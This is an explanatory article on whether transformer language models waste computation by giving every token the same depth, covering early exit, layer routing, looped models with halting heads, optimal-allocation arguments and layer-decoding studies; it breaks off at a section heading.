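# Whether language models waste computation by spending the same amount on every token, and how to measure it

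## What a language model spends on each token

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in tokens, which are common words, parts of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network that sends every token through the same stack of layers. Predicting the last word of "once upon a time" therefore takes as many layers as predicting the last digit of a long multiplication.

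Research on adaptive computation starts from the suspicion that transformers waste computation by spending the same amount on every token. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) points out that some tokens need less computation than others to predict accurately. The suspicion involves three separate claims. The first is that tokens differ in difficulty, meaning how badly the model predicts them. The second is that they differ in marginal benefit, meaning how much one more unit of computation improves the prediction. The third is that some allocation policy, a rule that sets how much computation each token receives, can use those differences to save computation. A token can be very difficult and still gain nothing from more computation, as with the next digit of a random serial number.

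### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and its 96 gigabytes of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes per token.

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through the layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the sum, a vector can skip a layer and still reach the next one in a usable form.

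A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. The attention part carries information between tokens. It computes three vectors from a token's current state: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

output = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

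Here K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. When generating text, a model stores a separate set of keys and values for every layer to avoid recomputing them. This causes a problem for any scheme that stops processing a token early. If a token stops at layer 8, it leaves no keys and values at layer 9, where a later token may need them.

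After the last layer, the model multiplies the token's vector by one more matrix, which has a row for every vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the results into a probability for each possible next token.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss is one common measure of difficulty. Another is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Unlike loss, entropy can be computed before the correct token is known.

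Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A loss of 3.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Both figures depend on the tokenizer, since longer tokens are harder to guess. Bits per byte (BPB) removes most of that dependence by dividing the loss by the length of the text:

BPB = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

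Kaplan and colleagues' text has 4.2 bytes per token, so a loss of 3.0 nats per token is 1.03 bits per byte (BPB). A difference of only 0.01 BPB is about 0.03 nats per token, or 3 percent in perplexity.

### Counting the operations

Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of learned weights, the model's parameters. Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) on each token, and attention comes on top. Kaplan and colleagues give the total as

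per-token compute ≈ 2N + 2 · L · n · d

for L layers, a context of n tokens and a residual stream d numbers wide. They leave the vocabulary matrices out of N.

A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2, has about 1.47 billion parameters by this count, so the first term is 2.9 billion operations. With a context of 1,024 tokens, attention adds 0.16 billion, or 5 percent. The attention term grows in proportion to the context and overtakes the first term at about 19,000 tokens. The attention term is also an average over the window. Later tokens attend to more of the window, so in a full window of 1,024 tokens the last token takes about 11 percent more operations than the first. Every token therefore goes through the same number of layers, but the number of operations is only approximately equal, because it increases with a token's position regardless of the token's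 difficulty.

Conventions for counting operations differ, which matters whenever someone claims that two models used equal compute. Among the published formulas compared in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the most important difference is that some count the half of the attention score matrix that covers future tokens, though an efficient program never computes it. Some formulas also leave out the final vocabulary matrix, which takes 0.16 billion operations in the example model, as many as two and a half layers. A policy that makes a full prediction after every layer to check whether it can stop could easily use more operations on checking than on the layers.

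Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token. Each layer holds several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. *MELINOE* (2026) reports that Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two, so 12.9 of its 46.7 billion parameters are active on any one token. At two operations per active parameter, the model performs about 26 billion operations on every token, easy or hard, because the router always picks two experts per layer.

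Models can vary their total computation by writing more tokens before they answer. A model that produces a thousand tokens of working before a one-word answer uses roughly a thousand times the computation of an immediate answer, though every token still receives the same depth. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) describes this and repeated internal passes as the two established ways of adding computation when a model is in use. The drawback of writing more is that every extra token lengthens the context and adds to the stored keys and values. Since a model with uniform depth can already spend more computation on a hard problem, the narrower question is whether it should spend the same amount on each token.

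### Three ways to spend unevenly

Early exit stops a token's computation before the last layer and predicts the next token from the state at that point. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) tried three signals for when to stop: the difference in probability between the two most likely next tokens, the similarity between a token's states at successive layers, and the output of a small trained classifier. Later tokens still need keys and values from the skipped layers, so the researchers copied the token's last computed state to each skipped layer and computed that layer's keys and values from it. A skipped layer therefore still requires some computation, because its key and value matrices are used, and these hold about a sixth of the weights in a standard layer.

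A model can route tokens around individual layers. At such a layer, a router scores every token, and a fixed share with the highest scores goes through the layer. The rest skip it and stay unchanged in the residual stream. A token can skip one layer and be processed by the next, which early exit does not allow. The designer sets the share in advance, as in Mixture-of-Depths, so the total computation is known before the model runs. A token that skips a layer supplies no keys or values there, so the router also determines which tokens the others can attend to at that layer.

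Looped models get their depth by applying one block of layers several times with the same weights. Each application is one iteration. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, writes an iteration as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where the block F revises a token's state h. A block of 12 layers run four times uses as much computation as 48 ordinary layers but stores the weights of only 12, so the 2N rule must count a weight each time the model uses it. To vary the depth, designers add a halting head, a small layer that reads a token's state after each iteration and gives the probability that the token should stop there. Moosa and colleagues freeze a stopped token's state and let later tokens read the keys and values from its deepest iteration. The computation and key-value storage of the looped part are then both proportional to the average number of iterations per token.

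### The halting distribution and the exit rule

The notation here follows Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run up to four iterations. After iteration t the halting head outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping now given that the token has not stopped before. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is

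pₜ = λₜ · (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last permitted iteration takes whatever probability remains, so that the pₜ sum to one. The exit rule adds up p₁, p₂ and so on, and stops the token at the first iteration where the running total reaches a threshold q. Suppose the head gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three of four iterations:

| Iteration | λₜ | pₜ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
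| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (last) | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.3 the token stops after two iterations, with q = 0.5 after three, and with q = 0.9 it runs all four. The average of the distribution, called the expected depth, is 2.8 iterations whatever the threshold. But the amount of computation depends on the realized depth, the average number of iterations that tokens actually run under a given stopping rule. For the larger Ouro model, *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports an expected depth of 3.41 out of 4 iterations. The realized depth was 3.55 at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.998 at 0.9.

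The depth at which a token exits can differ from the depth the model actually computes. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that Ouro's released code runs all four iterations for every token and uses the exit rule only to pick which iteration's state to predict from, so the rule saves no computation. The savings in that paper come from a modified procedure that treats the iterations after the exit as skipped.

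Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary training makes the halting head's distribution collapse onto the last iteration. Later iterations predict better, so they receive more probability and therefore more training, which improves them further. To prevent this, they add a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the head to continue if the latest iteration lowered the token's loss by more than about 0.005 nats, and to stop otherwise. This target measures the marginal benefit of iterating, so a token whose prediction is terrible but can't be improved should stop at once.

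### From Adaptive Computation Time to CALM

The idea of varying computation across a sequence predates transformer language models. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a halting unit to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, so that they could take several internal steps per item. The network moved to the next item once the unit's outputs added up to 0.99, and the training loss included a penalty for each step. One synthetic task was to decide whether a list held an odd or even number of ones, for which guessing gives a 50 percent error rate. Networks without the halting unit had an error rate of almost 40 percent. With the unit and a small enough penalty, the error rate fell below 5 percent.

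On Wikipedia text, however, Graves's networks predicted characters about equally well with and without the extra steps. They took more steps at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops, but no additional steps on random ID numbers, where loss and entropy were both high. So the earliest experiment on natural text already showed that the characters that are hardest to predict are not necessarily the ones where more computation helps most.

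*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the mechanism to a looped transformer, with a separate halting decision for each position. On a set of question-answering puzzles, the average number of steps rose from 2.3 for questions that needed one supporting fact to 3.8 for those that needed three. Halting improved accuracy on several small structured tasks of this kind but slightly worsened machine translation.

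*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to ordinary transformers with distinct layers. On German-to-English translation, its model matched a well-tuned six-layer baseline while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers, which generate the output. Part of this saving did not require distinguishing between tokens, since the same model also matched the baseline when every token stopped at the third layer.

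Graves's method was hard to tune because results varied widely with the size of the step penalty. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced it with the conditional probabilities λₜ described above, and trained the halting distribution to stay near a preset one instead of penalizing steps. Their network solved the same kind of question-answering puzzles in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. However, it set the number of steps for a whole input rather than for each item, and Banino and colleagues recommended doing the same in transformers.

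Confident Adaptive Language Modeling, or CALM, applied early exit to each token as the model generated text. Schuster and colleagues calibrated the stopping threshold so that the finished text would, with high probability, stay within a chosen distance of what the full model would have written. They reported speedups of up to three times across summarization, translation and question answering. Meanwhile, halting became less common in looped models, and later variants often kept the shared weights without it. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) dates the revival of shared weights with halting to 2025 and 2026.

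### Three senses of inefficiency

"Wasteful" can mean that a model performs operations it could skip with little or no change in its predictions. Counting layers or FLOPs can determine whether this is so, if the count includes the routers, halting heads and confidence checks needed to skip those operations.

Wasted computation can also mean wasted time or money, which depends on the hardware as well as the arithmetic. Processors run fastest when they do the same thing to many tokens at once, and tokens that stop at different depths break up the batch. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, warns that variation meant to save computation can therefore lower the number of tokens a system produces per second. In mixture-of-experts models, too, time doesn't depend only on the number of operations. Each token takes the same number, but a batch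 must load every expert that any of its tokens needs, and *MoE-Spec* (2026) points out that this can approach the full set.

Finally, a model can be inefficient because using the same amount of computation differently would improve its predictions. This can happen even if every layer slightly lowers the loss on every token, since moving some computation from one token to another could still lower the total loss. Detecting this inefficiency requires comparing whole models or policies that use equal computation, because inspecting one model for idle layers would miss it.

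## When equal spending per token is suboptimal

Whether moving computation between tokens would improve a model's predictions can be written as an optimization problem. Let Lᵢ(c) be the loss on token i after c units of computation, where a unit is one layer or one iteration. The best allocation policy solves

minimize L₁(c₁) + L₂(c₂) + … + Lₙ(cₙ), subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = C

where C is the total budget.

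### The condition for an optimal allocation

Suppose one more iteration would lower the loss on token A by 0.3 nats, and one fewer would raise the loss on token B by 0.1. Moving an iteration from B to A then lowers the total loss by 0.2 at no extra cost. An allocation can be optimal only if no such move remains. If computation comes in arbitrarily small amounts, every token must therefore have the same marginal benefit:

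−L₁′(c₁) = −L₂′(c₂) = … = −Lₙ′(cₙ) = λ

The same condition follows from adding λ · (c₁ + … + cₙ − C) to the total loss and setting the derivative with respect to each cᵢ to zero. Here λ is how much loss the last unit of computation removes, whichever token receives it. The exceptions are tokens at the minimum depth, whose marginal benefit can be below λ because their computation can't be reduced further, and tokens at the maximum depth, whose marginal benefit can be above λ because they can't receive more. When computation is added in whole iterations, the largest reduction in loss from adding an iteration to any token must not exceed the smallest increase in loss from removing one from any other token.

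If every loss curve is falling and convex, so that each iteration helps less than the one before, an allocation is optimal when the marginal benefit of another iteration is the same for every token. Uniform depth is then optimal only if the marginal benefits are equal at that depth. They can be equal even when some tokens are much harder than others. If one token's loss is 4 nats above another's at every depth, the two curves have the same slope, and the tokens should get the same computation.

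Varying computation across tokens may also save little even when marginal benefits differ widely. Suppose computation can reduce only part of each token's loss, and that at depth c this part is 1/c nats for half the tokens and 4/c for the other half. At a uniform depth of 3, the second half gains four times as much from further computation, and the reducible part averages 0.83 nats. Giving the first half a depth of 2 and the second a depth of 4 equalizes their marginal benefits and lowers the average to 0.75 nats. A uniform model would need a depth of 3.33 to match that, so the ideal policy saves 10 percent of the computation.

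### Curves that are flat and then drop

The condition is less useful when a loss curve isn't convex. Consider three identical tokens, each with a loss of 4.0 at depths 1 to 3 and 0.5 at depth 4. At a uniform depth of 2, the total loss is 12. Moving one iteration from one token to another doesn't help, because a token's loss doesn't fall until depth 4. But running one token for four iterations and the other two for one each also uses six iterations and lowers the total loss to 8.5.

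These tokens are identical, so it doesn't matter which one gets the extra iterations. A policy can therefore beat uniform depth by allocating iterations unevenly, even if it doesn't choose tokens well.

A rule that stops a token when its latest iteration brought little improvement can also miss late drops. It would stop all three tokens at depth 2. Ouro's halting head could make this mistake, since its second training stage uses the latest iteration's improvement as its target. Among the tokens that Ouro's head ran for all four iterations, *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* found that the second, third and fourth iterations lowered the average loss by 0.94, 2.32 and 1.14 nats, so the marginal benefit rose before it fell. Loss can even rise with depth. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which further iterations moved a prediction away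 from an initially correct token.

A more robust method compares all depths at once. For a given penalty λ per unit of computation, each token gets the depth that minimizes Lᵢ(c) + λc. The resulting allocation has the lowest total loss possible for the total computation it uses, whatever the shapes of the curves. If another allocation had the same total computation and a lower total loss, at least one token in it would have a lower value of Lᵢ(c) + λc, which contradicts the choice of depths. Elbayad and colleagues used this form in 2019 to produce training targets for their exit classifier. For each sequence, they picked the exit that maximized the log-likelihood of the correct output minus λ times the number of layers used.

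The same problem arises outside language modeling. *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026) divides a budget of image tokens between two tiers. In one tier, successive blocks of 32 tokens reduced the error by 0.043, 0.023 and 0.064. Because these gains don't shrink steadily, equalizing slopes could have led to a poor allocation, so the method searches every feasible pair of budgets instead.

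### Why difficulty is the wrong target

A token's expected loss has two parts: the uncertainty in the text itself, which remains even for a reader who knows the true probabilities, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. More computation can shrink only the gap. For example, the next digit of a random serial number has an expected loss of at least 2.30 nats (the natural logarithm of 10), however deep the model is.

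An example with three groups of tokens shows what happens when a policy ignores this distinction. Half the tokens have a loss of 0.10 at any depth. Another 20% have losses of 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.25 at depths 1 to 4. The remaining 30% are unpredictable and have a loss of 5.0 at any depth.

| Policy | Average depth | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at depth 1 | 1.0 | 2.15 |
| Every token at depth 2 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
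| Every token at depth 4 | 4.0 | 1.80 |
| Depth 2 for the improvable fifth, 1 for the rest | 1.2 | 1.95 |
| Depth 4 for the improvable fifth, 1 for the rest | 1.6 | 1.80 |
| Depth 4 for the three tenths with the highest loss, 1 for the rest | 1.9 | 2.15 |
| Depth 4 for the half with the highest loss, 1 for the rest | 2.5 | 1.80 |

Running extra iterations only on the fifth of tokens that can improve matches the quality of full depth with 40 percent of the iterations. Running them on the highest-loss tokens instead gives no better quality than running every token once, because those tokens can't improve. A uniform depth of 2 gives better quality with almost the same compute.

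Difficulty is still a useful signal. When the policy based on difficulty extends its deep treatment to half the tokens, it includes the improvable ones and reaches 1.80, which uniform depth would need four iterations to match. The policy succeeds because it skips the easy tokens. Loss can't fall below zero, so a token with a loss of 0.10 can gain at most 0.10 from further computation. Low loss is therefore a good reason to stop, although high loss is only weak evidence that more computation will help.

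Nobody observes the two parts of the loss separately in real text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sorts tokens into six groups by the entropy of another model's predictions, and warns that this entropy is a proxy for difficulty rather than a measure of irreducible randomness. Models trained from different random seeds continued to disagree more on the high-entropy tokens as they grew. Since models that disagree can't all have the true probabilities, some of the loss on those tokens must come from the models rather than the text.

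Training methods often use a token's difficulty as the target for how much computation it gets. *Closing the Loop* (2026) criticizes a scheme that assigns each token a depth according to its loss under a separate reference model, and proposes using the first iteration at which the looped model itself predicts the token correctly. Even a trained halting head can end up giving more iterations to harder tokens. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, one head gave the most iterations to the fifth of tokens with the highest loss, although the middle fifth gained most from depth.

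Marginal benefit can rise or fall with difficulty. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this for whole tasks in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, where they measured how much more often a premium tier of systems succeeded than a cheap one. On 300 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, this gain had a correlation of −0.78 with difficulty. That is partly because no system solved 76 of the tasks, which gives them maximum difficulty and zero gain by construction. Without those tasks, the correlation was still −0.49. On 150 mathematics problems, the correlation was +0.26, and sending the hardest problems to the premium tier worked best. So a policy based on difficulty may do well on one kind of problem and badly on another.

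### A price per token for whole questions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, apply the same reasoning to whole questions. Here the computation is the number of tokens n that a model writes before answering, and the value of spending n tokens on a question is

U(n) = P(correct | n) − λ · C(n)

where C(n) is the cost, usually proportional to n. The model should continue writing while another token raises the probability of a correct answer by more than its price, λ · C′(n), and then stop.

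To connect this rule to difficulty, Wu and colleagues assume that at any given length, harder questions gain at least as much from another token as easier ones. Difficulty and marginal benefit then rank questions the same way. The unpredictable tokens in the three-group example would violate this assumption, as would software tasks that no system can solve. Wu and colleagues say their training algorithm, CODA, doesn't require it. CODA has the model attempt each question 16 times. If more than 75 percent of the attempts succeed, longer answers receive less reward. If fewer than 25 percent succeed, longer correct answers receive more, so the model has no incentive to write at length on questions it never solves. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with CODA used 16 percent fewer tokens on average than with standard reinforcement learning, and had the highest average accuracy of the methods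 tested. Most of the reduction came from easy questions.

Wu and colleagues also describe their allocation as charging a lower price per token on harder questions. Any allocation can be described this way if the prices are chosen to fit it. But if the prices differ, an extra token brings less benefit on a low-price question than on a high-price one, so moving tokens to the high-price question would produce more correct answers in total.

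*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same compute penalty to every question. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on mathematics problems, it calculates the best number of attempts per question, from 1 to 16, as the penalty rises. That number falls to one almost immediately for easy questions. It also falls quickly for hard questions that more attempts don't help solve, and stays high only for questions in between.

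### What a policy can know in advance

All of these calculations use loss or accuracy curves that a model in use doesn't have. A hindsight oracle has them because it picks each token's depth after seeing the right answer. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) states formally that a real policy may depend on the input and the model's parameters, but not on the true label. During text generation, a policy can't depend on future tokens either, as *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out. Mixture-of-Depths runs into this restriction because whether a token's score ranks among the highest depends on the tokens after it. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained a predictor to guess the outcome from the current token's state, and it quickly reached 99 percent accuracy.

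Predicting which tokens will benefit is harder than predicting which are difficult. *LEV* (2026), a study of looped models that answer decision questions, tested whether confidence could do both. It measured how often confidence ranked a random pair of cases correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. Confidence scored 0.67 to 0.83 at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.46 to 0.61 at separating errors that more iterations would fix from other errors. He and colleagues found a similar problem with whole tasks, where language models' forecasts of the gain from the premium tier had almost no correlation with the actual gain. After a failed first attempt, however, an automatic verifier's score gave some indication of whether further attempts would succeed. This suggests that a policy should do better if it decides during the computation, as halting heads do, rather than beforehand.

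A hindsight oracle also benefits from luck. Suppose the next token depends on a fair coin toss, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 after one iteration and 0.4 after two. The two predictions are equally good, and any policy that chooses between them before the result is known has an expected loss of 0.71 nats. The oracle chooses after the result is known, so it always picks the iteration that favored the correct side, for a loss of 0.51. No real policy can achieve this apparent gain of 0.20 nats, since even a perfect predictor would have an expected loss of 0.69.

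The bias grows with the number of depths to choose from. If a token's losses at different depths are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the lowest of two losses is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of four is 1.03 below, and the lowest of eight is 1.42 below. Losses at successive depths are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

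Oracles that count correct predictions have the same weakness. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2025) gave a looped model a second pass only on tokens it had first predicted wrongly. The model predicted 73.1 percent of tokens correctly with one pass, 79.7 percent with two passes on every token, and 81.8 percent with the oracle. The second pass fixed 8.7 percent of predictions and spoiled 2.1 percent, so the oracle beat two passes only by avoiding the spoiled predictions. A real policy could avoid them only by recognizing that the first prediction was already right. *RecurTrace* (2026) similarly credits a model with an answer if any depth gets it right, and correctly presents the result as an upper bound.

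No real policy can gain more than an oracle, so a small oracle gain rules out a large real one, but a real policy may fall far short of a large oracle gain. Choosing the policy on one set of data and scoring it on another gives a more realistic estimate. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained their models on one set of 50,000 expressions, chose stopping thresholds on a second and reported results on a third for the arithmetic experiments in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. The test data should also resemble the data the model will process in use. In *LEV*, when one model stopped after a single iteration, its answers were 94.8 percent correct on the data used to set the threshold but only 78.9 percent correct on new data, although its confidence was almost the same.

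### What the argument assumes

The optimization treats losses as separable, meaning that computation on one token affects only that token's loss. But attention at later tokens uses that token's keys and values, so the marginal benefit of its computation includes the effect on their losses. More depth might therefore be worthwhile for a token even if its own loss barely falls.

Another assumption is that computation can move freely between tokens. In Mixture-of-Depths, each routed layer processes a fixed number of tokens per sequence, so the router can move computation from easy tokens to hard ones within a sequence, but not from an easy sequence to a hard one.

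Deciding how much computation to spend on each token must also take little computation. If a looped model as wide as the largest GPT-2 repeated a 12-layer block and made a full prediction after every iteration to check whether to stop, the checks would add about a fifth to its computation. That is twice the 10 percent saving in the example with curves of 1/c and 4/c. A halting head uses much less computation, but it has to learn when to stop.

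The argument also assumes that the loss curves are fixed, but training can change them. Popescu and colleagues point out that when a model is trained together with a halting head, the head's probabilities usually also determine how strongly training improves each iteration. A poor result could therefore come from bad stopping decisions or from intermediate states that are weak because of how the model was trained with the head.

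### What the evidence would have to show

Measurements on trained models can support the argument if they find that, at the same depth, some tokens benefit more than others from additional computation. A wide spread of losses wouldn't be enough, and neither would many tokens settling early, unless others continue to improve. On tasks of known difficulty, harder problems would have to become solvable with more iterations, not just fail more often. A policy would also have to give those problems the extra iterations without being told which problems are harder.

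To show in training runs that equal spending is suboptimal, a model that spends unevenly would have to beat a uniform-depth baseline that uses the same total computation. The baseline should be well trained for the depth at which it runs, since a weak one would make any policy look good. Even in a fair comparison, the gain could come from uneven spending alone, as with the three identical tokens, rather than from the choice of which tokens get more computation. To show that this choice helps, researchers need a shuffle test, in which they assign the same depths to tokens at random and find that the loss gets worse.

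Doing fewer operations would then have to reduce the time a system takes to generate text for many users at once. The model would also have to stay accurate on actual tasks, because an average over all tokens can hide errors on the few that determine an answer.

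## What trained models show about how much depth tokens need

Researchers can decode a trained model's prediction after each layer. If the prediction is complete well before the last layer, the remaining layers seem wasted. If predictions for some tokens are complete much earlier than for others, using the same number of layers for every token seems wasteful too. Most such studies record when a prediction stops changing, but a layer's marginal benefit depends on how much it lowers the loss.

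### Decoding an unfinished prediction

The simplest way to decode an intermediate state, called the logit lens, is to treat it as if it came from the last layer. The method applies the model's final normalization and its vocabulary matrix W to the state hₗ at layer l:

prediction at layer l = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

The result is often unreadable because intermediate layers represent information differently from the last one. A tuned lens first transforms the state hₗ into Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where the matrix Aₗ and offset bₗ are trained for each layer to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the decoded prediction and the final one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

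Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much this correction matters at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. An early prediction counted as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together held 90 percent of the full model's probability. Using a fitted matrix raised the share of acceptable early predictions from at most 1.4 percent to between 61 and 78 percent, depending on the kind of text. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network added less than one percentage point, so the remaining errors probably came from information missing at that layer rather than from a weak decoder. The plain logit lens can therefore make a token appear to need every layer when its prediction was present much earlier in another form.

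Looped models mostly avoid this problem because every iteration ends at the same point in the network. The model's own output layers can therefore decode the result of each iteration.

Studies also differ in how they define a settled prediction. Under the loosest definition, a token settles at the first layer where its top prediction matches the final one. A stricter definition also requires that the top prediction not change after that layer. Other studies compare whole distributions or the hidden states themselves. All of these definitions measure agreement with the model's own later layers, not with the correct next token.

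The loosest definition includes lucky guesses. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80 percent of these early guesses changed by the last layer. The rest matched the final prediction, but a model can do that with almost no context by guessing a comma or "the".

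### How early layered models could stop

In 2022, Schuster and colleagues used the loosest definition to estimate how much computation their early-exit method, CALM, could save. Their oracle stopped each token at the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. When summarizing news articles, it used an average of 1.53 of the model's eight decoder layers per token. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 at full depth. The average was 1.3 layers for translation and 1.2 for question answering.

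The conditions favored early exit because a separate encoder had already processed the whole article at full depth, and Schuster and colleagues had trained every decoder layer to predict the next token. Rules without access to the last layer's choice needed far more depth. The best one used an average of 5.73 of the eight layers to keep the summaries within a strict tolerance of the full model's, and its check after each layer more than doubled the decoder's operations. A rule that stopped when a token's state barely changed between layers often did worse than stopping every token at the same depth.

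A stricter test on newer models found almost no early convergence. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) compared each token's state at every fourth layer with its final state. It counted a token as converged if the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, exceeded 0.98. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, hardly any of the 339,853 calibration tokens passed at any checkpoint up to 28 layers into the network, and all of them passed at the next one, labeled layer 31. Qwen3-8B and GPT-2 gave equivalent results. The paper calls layer 31 the penultimate checkpoint, but its numbering starts at zero, so this is the last of the model's 32 layers, and the test there compares the final state with itself.

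TIDE's exit rates need the same correction. On 16 prompts, all 322 of the DeepSeek model's tokens exited "early", but 306 exited at layer 31 and only 16, or 5 percent, at layer 11. Since there were also 16 prompts, those 16 may have been one unusual token per prompt, such as the first, rather than easy words in general. When the model generated an answer to a math problem, 98 to 99 percent of tokens exited, all at layer 31.

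TIDE cut the DeepSeek model's prompt-processing time by up to 7.2 percent. The model's throughput rose by 6.6 percent for single prompts but fell by 16.3 percent for batches of eight. Qwen3-8B's throughput rose by 5.0 percent for single prompts and 8.1 percent for batches of eight. Jaber and Jaber attribute these gains to faster code for the checks and a shortcut around the final normalization. The gains did not come from skipping layers, because TIDE runs every layer before choosing which state to decode.

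Two states can point in different directions and still produce the same top token, so a prediction may be finished even if the similarity is below 0.98. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested predictions more directly in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. Their oracle stopped processing a token at the first layer whose vocabulary scores were similar enough to the final layer's. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the accuracy loss to about 5 percent.

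| Model | Layers skipped, exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped, math word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit. Their Llama results fit that trend, but GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the most room of any model tested. The Qwen models became more suitable for early exit over three generations, rising from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 on an overall score that combines similarity with the share of layers skipped.

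The savings may also be very small because Wei and colleagues applied each model's own output layer to intermediate states without a fitted matrix. Kaplan found that predictions made this way are almost useless halfway through a small model. The table is therefore good evidence that existing models can't stop early without modification, but weak evidence that their tokens need nearly every layer.

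Training also changes how early a prediction becomes readable. A version of Llama3-8B trained for early exit scored 0.54 for suitability, while the original scored 0.46. Training without that goal had the opposite effect in Pythia-12B, whose middle layers grew less similar to the last one as pretraining progressed. The depth at which a token settles therefore depends partly on what the designers trained the intermediate layers to do.

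### What the upper layers do

Another approach is to remove a layer and see what changes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on later layers and little effect on the predictions for later tokens. Both affected the current prediction about as much. The logit lens also showed the decoded predictions beginning to approach the final one around the middle of the network. They conclude that the upper half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token instead of building new intermediate results.

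Csordás and colleagues consider this wasteful, since most tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens. But their evidence doesn't support giving tokens different depths. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later predictions. This average should rise if hard problems rely on deeper layers, but it didn't rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They had only 20 examples per level, though the result held on both datasets. If every problem uses the layers in the same way, a designer could make the whole model shallower or train it differently.

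The result also doesn't rule out that more depth would help with hard problems, because a standard transformer may never have learned to use its layers differently for different problems. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, most clearly in a model that shared weights across layers.

Gupta and colleagues did find differences between tokens. In their four models, function words such as "the" and "of" became highly ranked predictions in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. When a factual answer took several tokens, the first one appeared much later in the network than the rest, presumably because the first token makes the others easy to guess, as in "New York City". The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. A token can become the leading candidate early while the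 upper layers continue to adjust its probability much as they do for any other token.

### Where small and large models disagree

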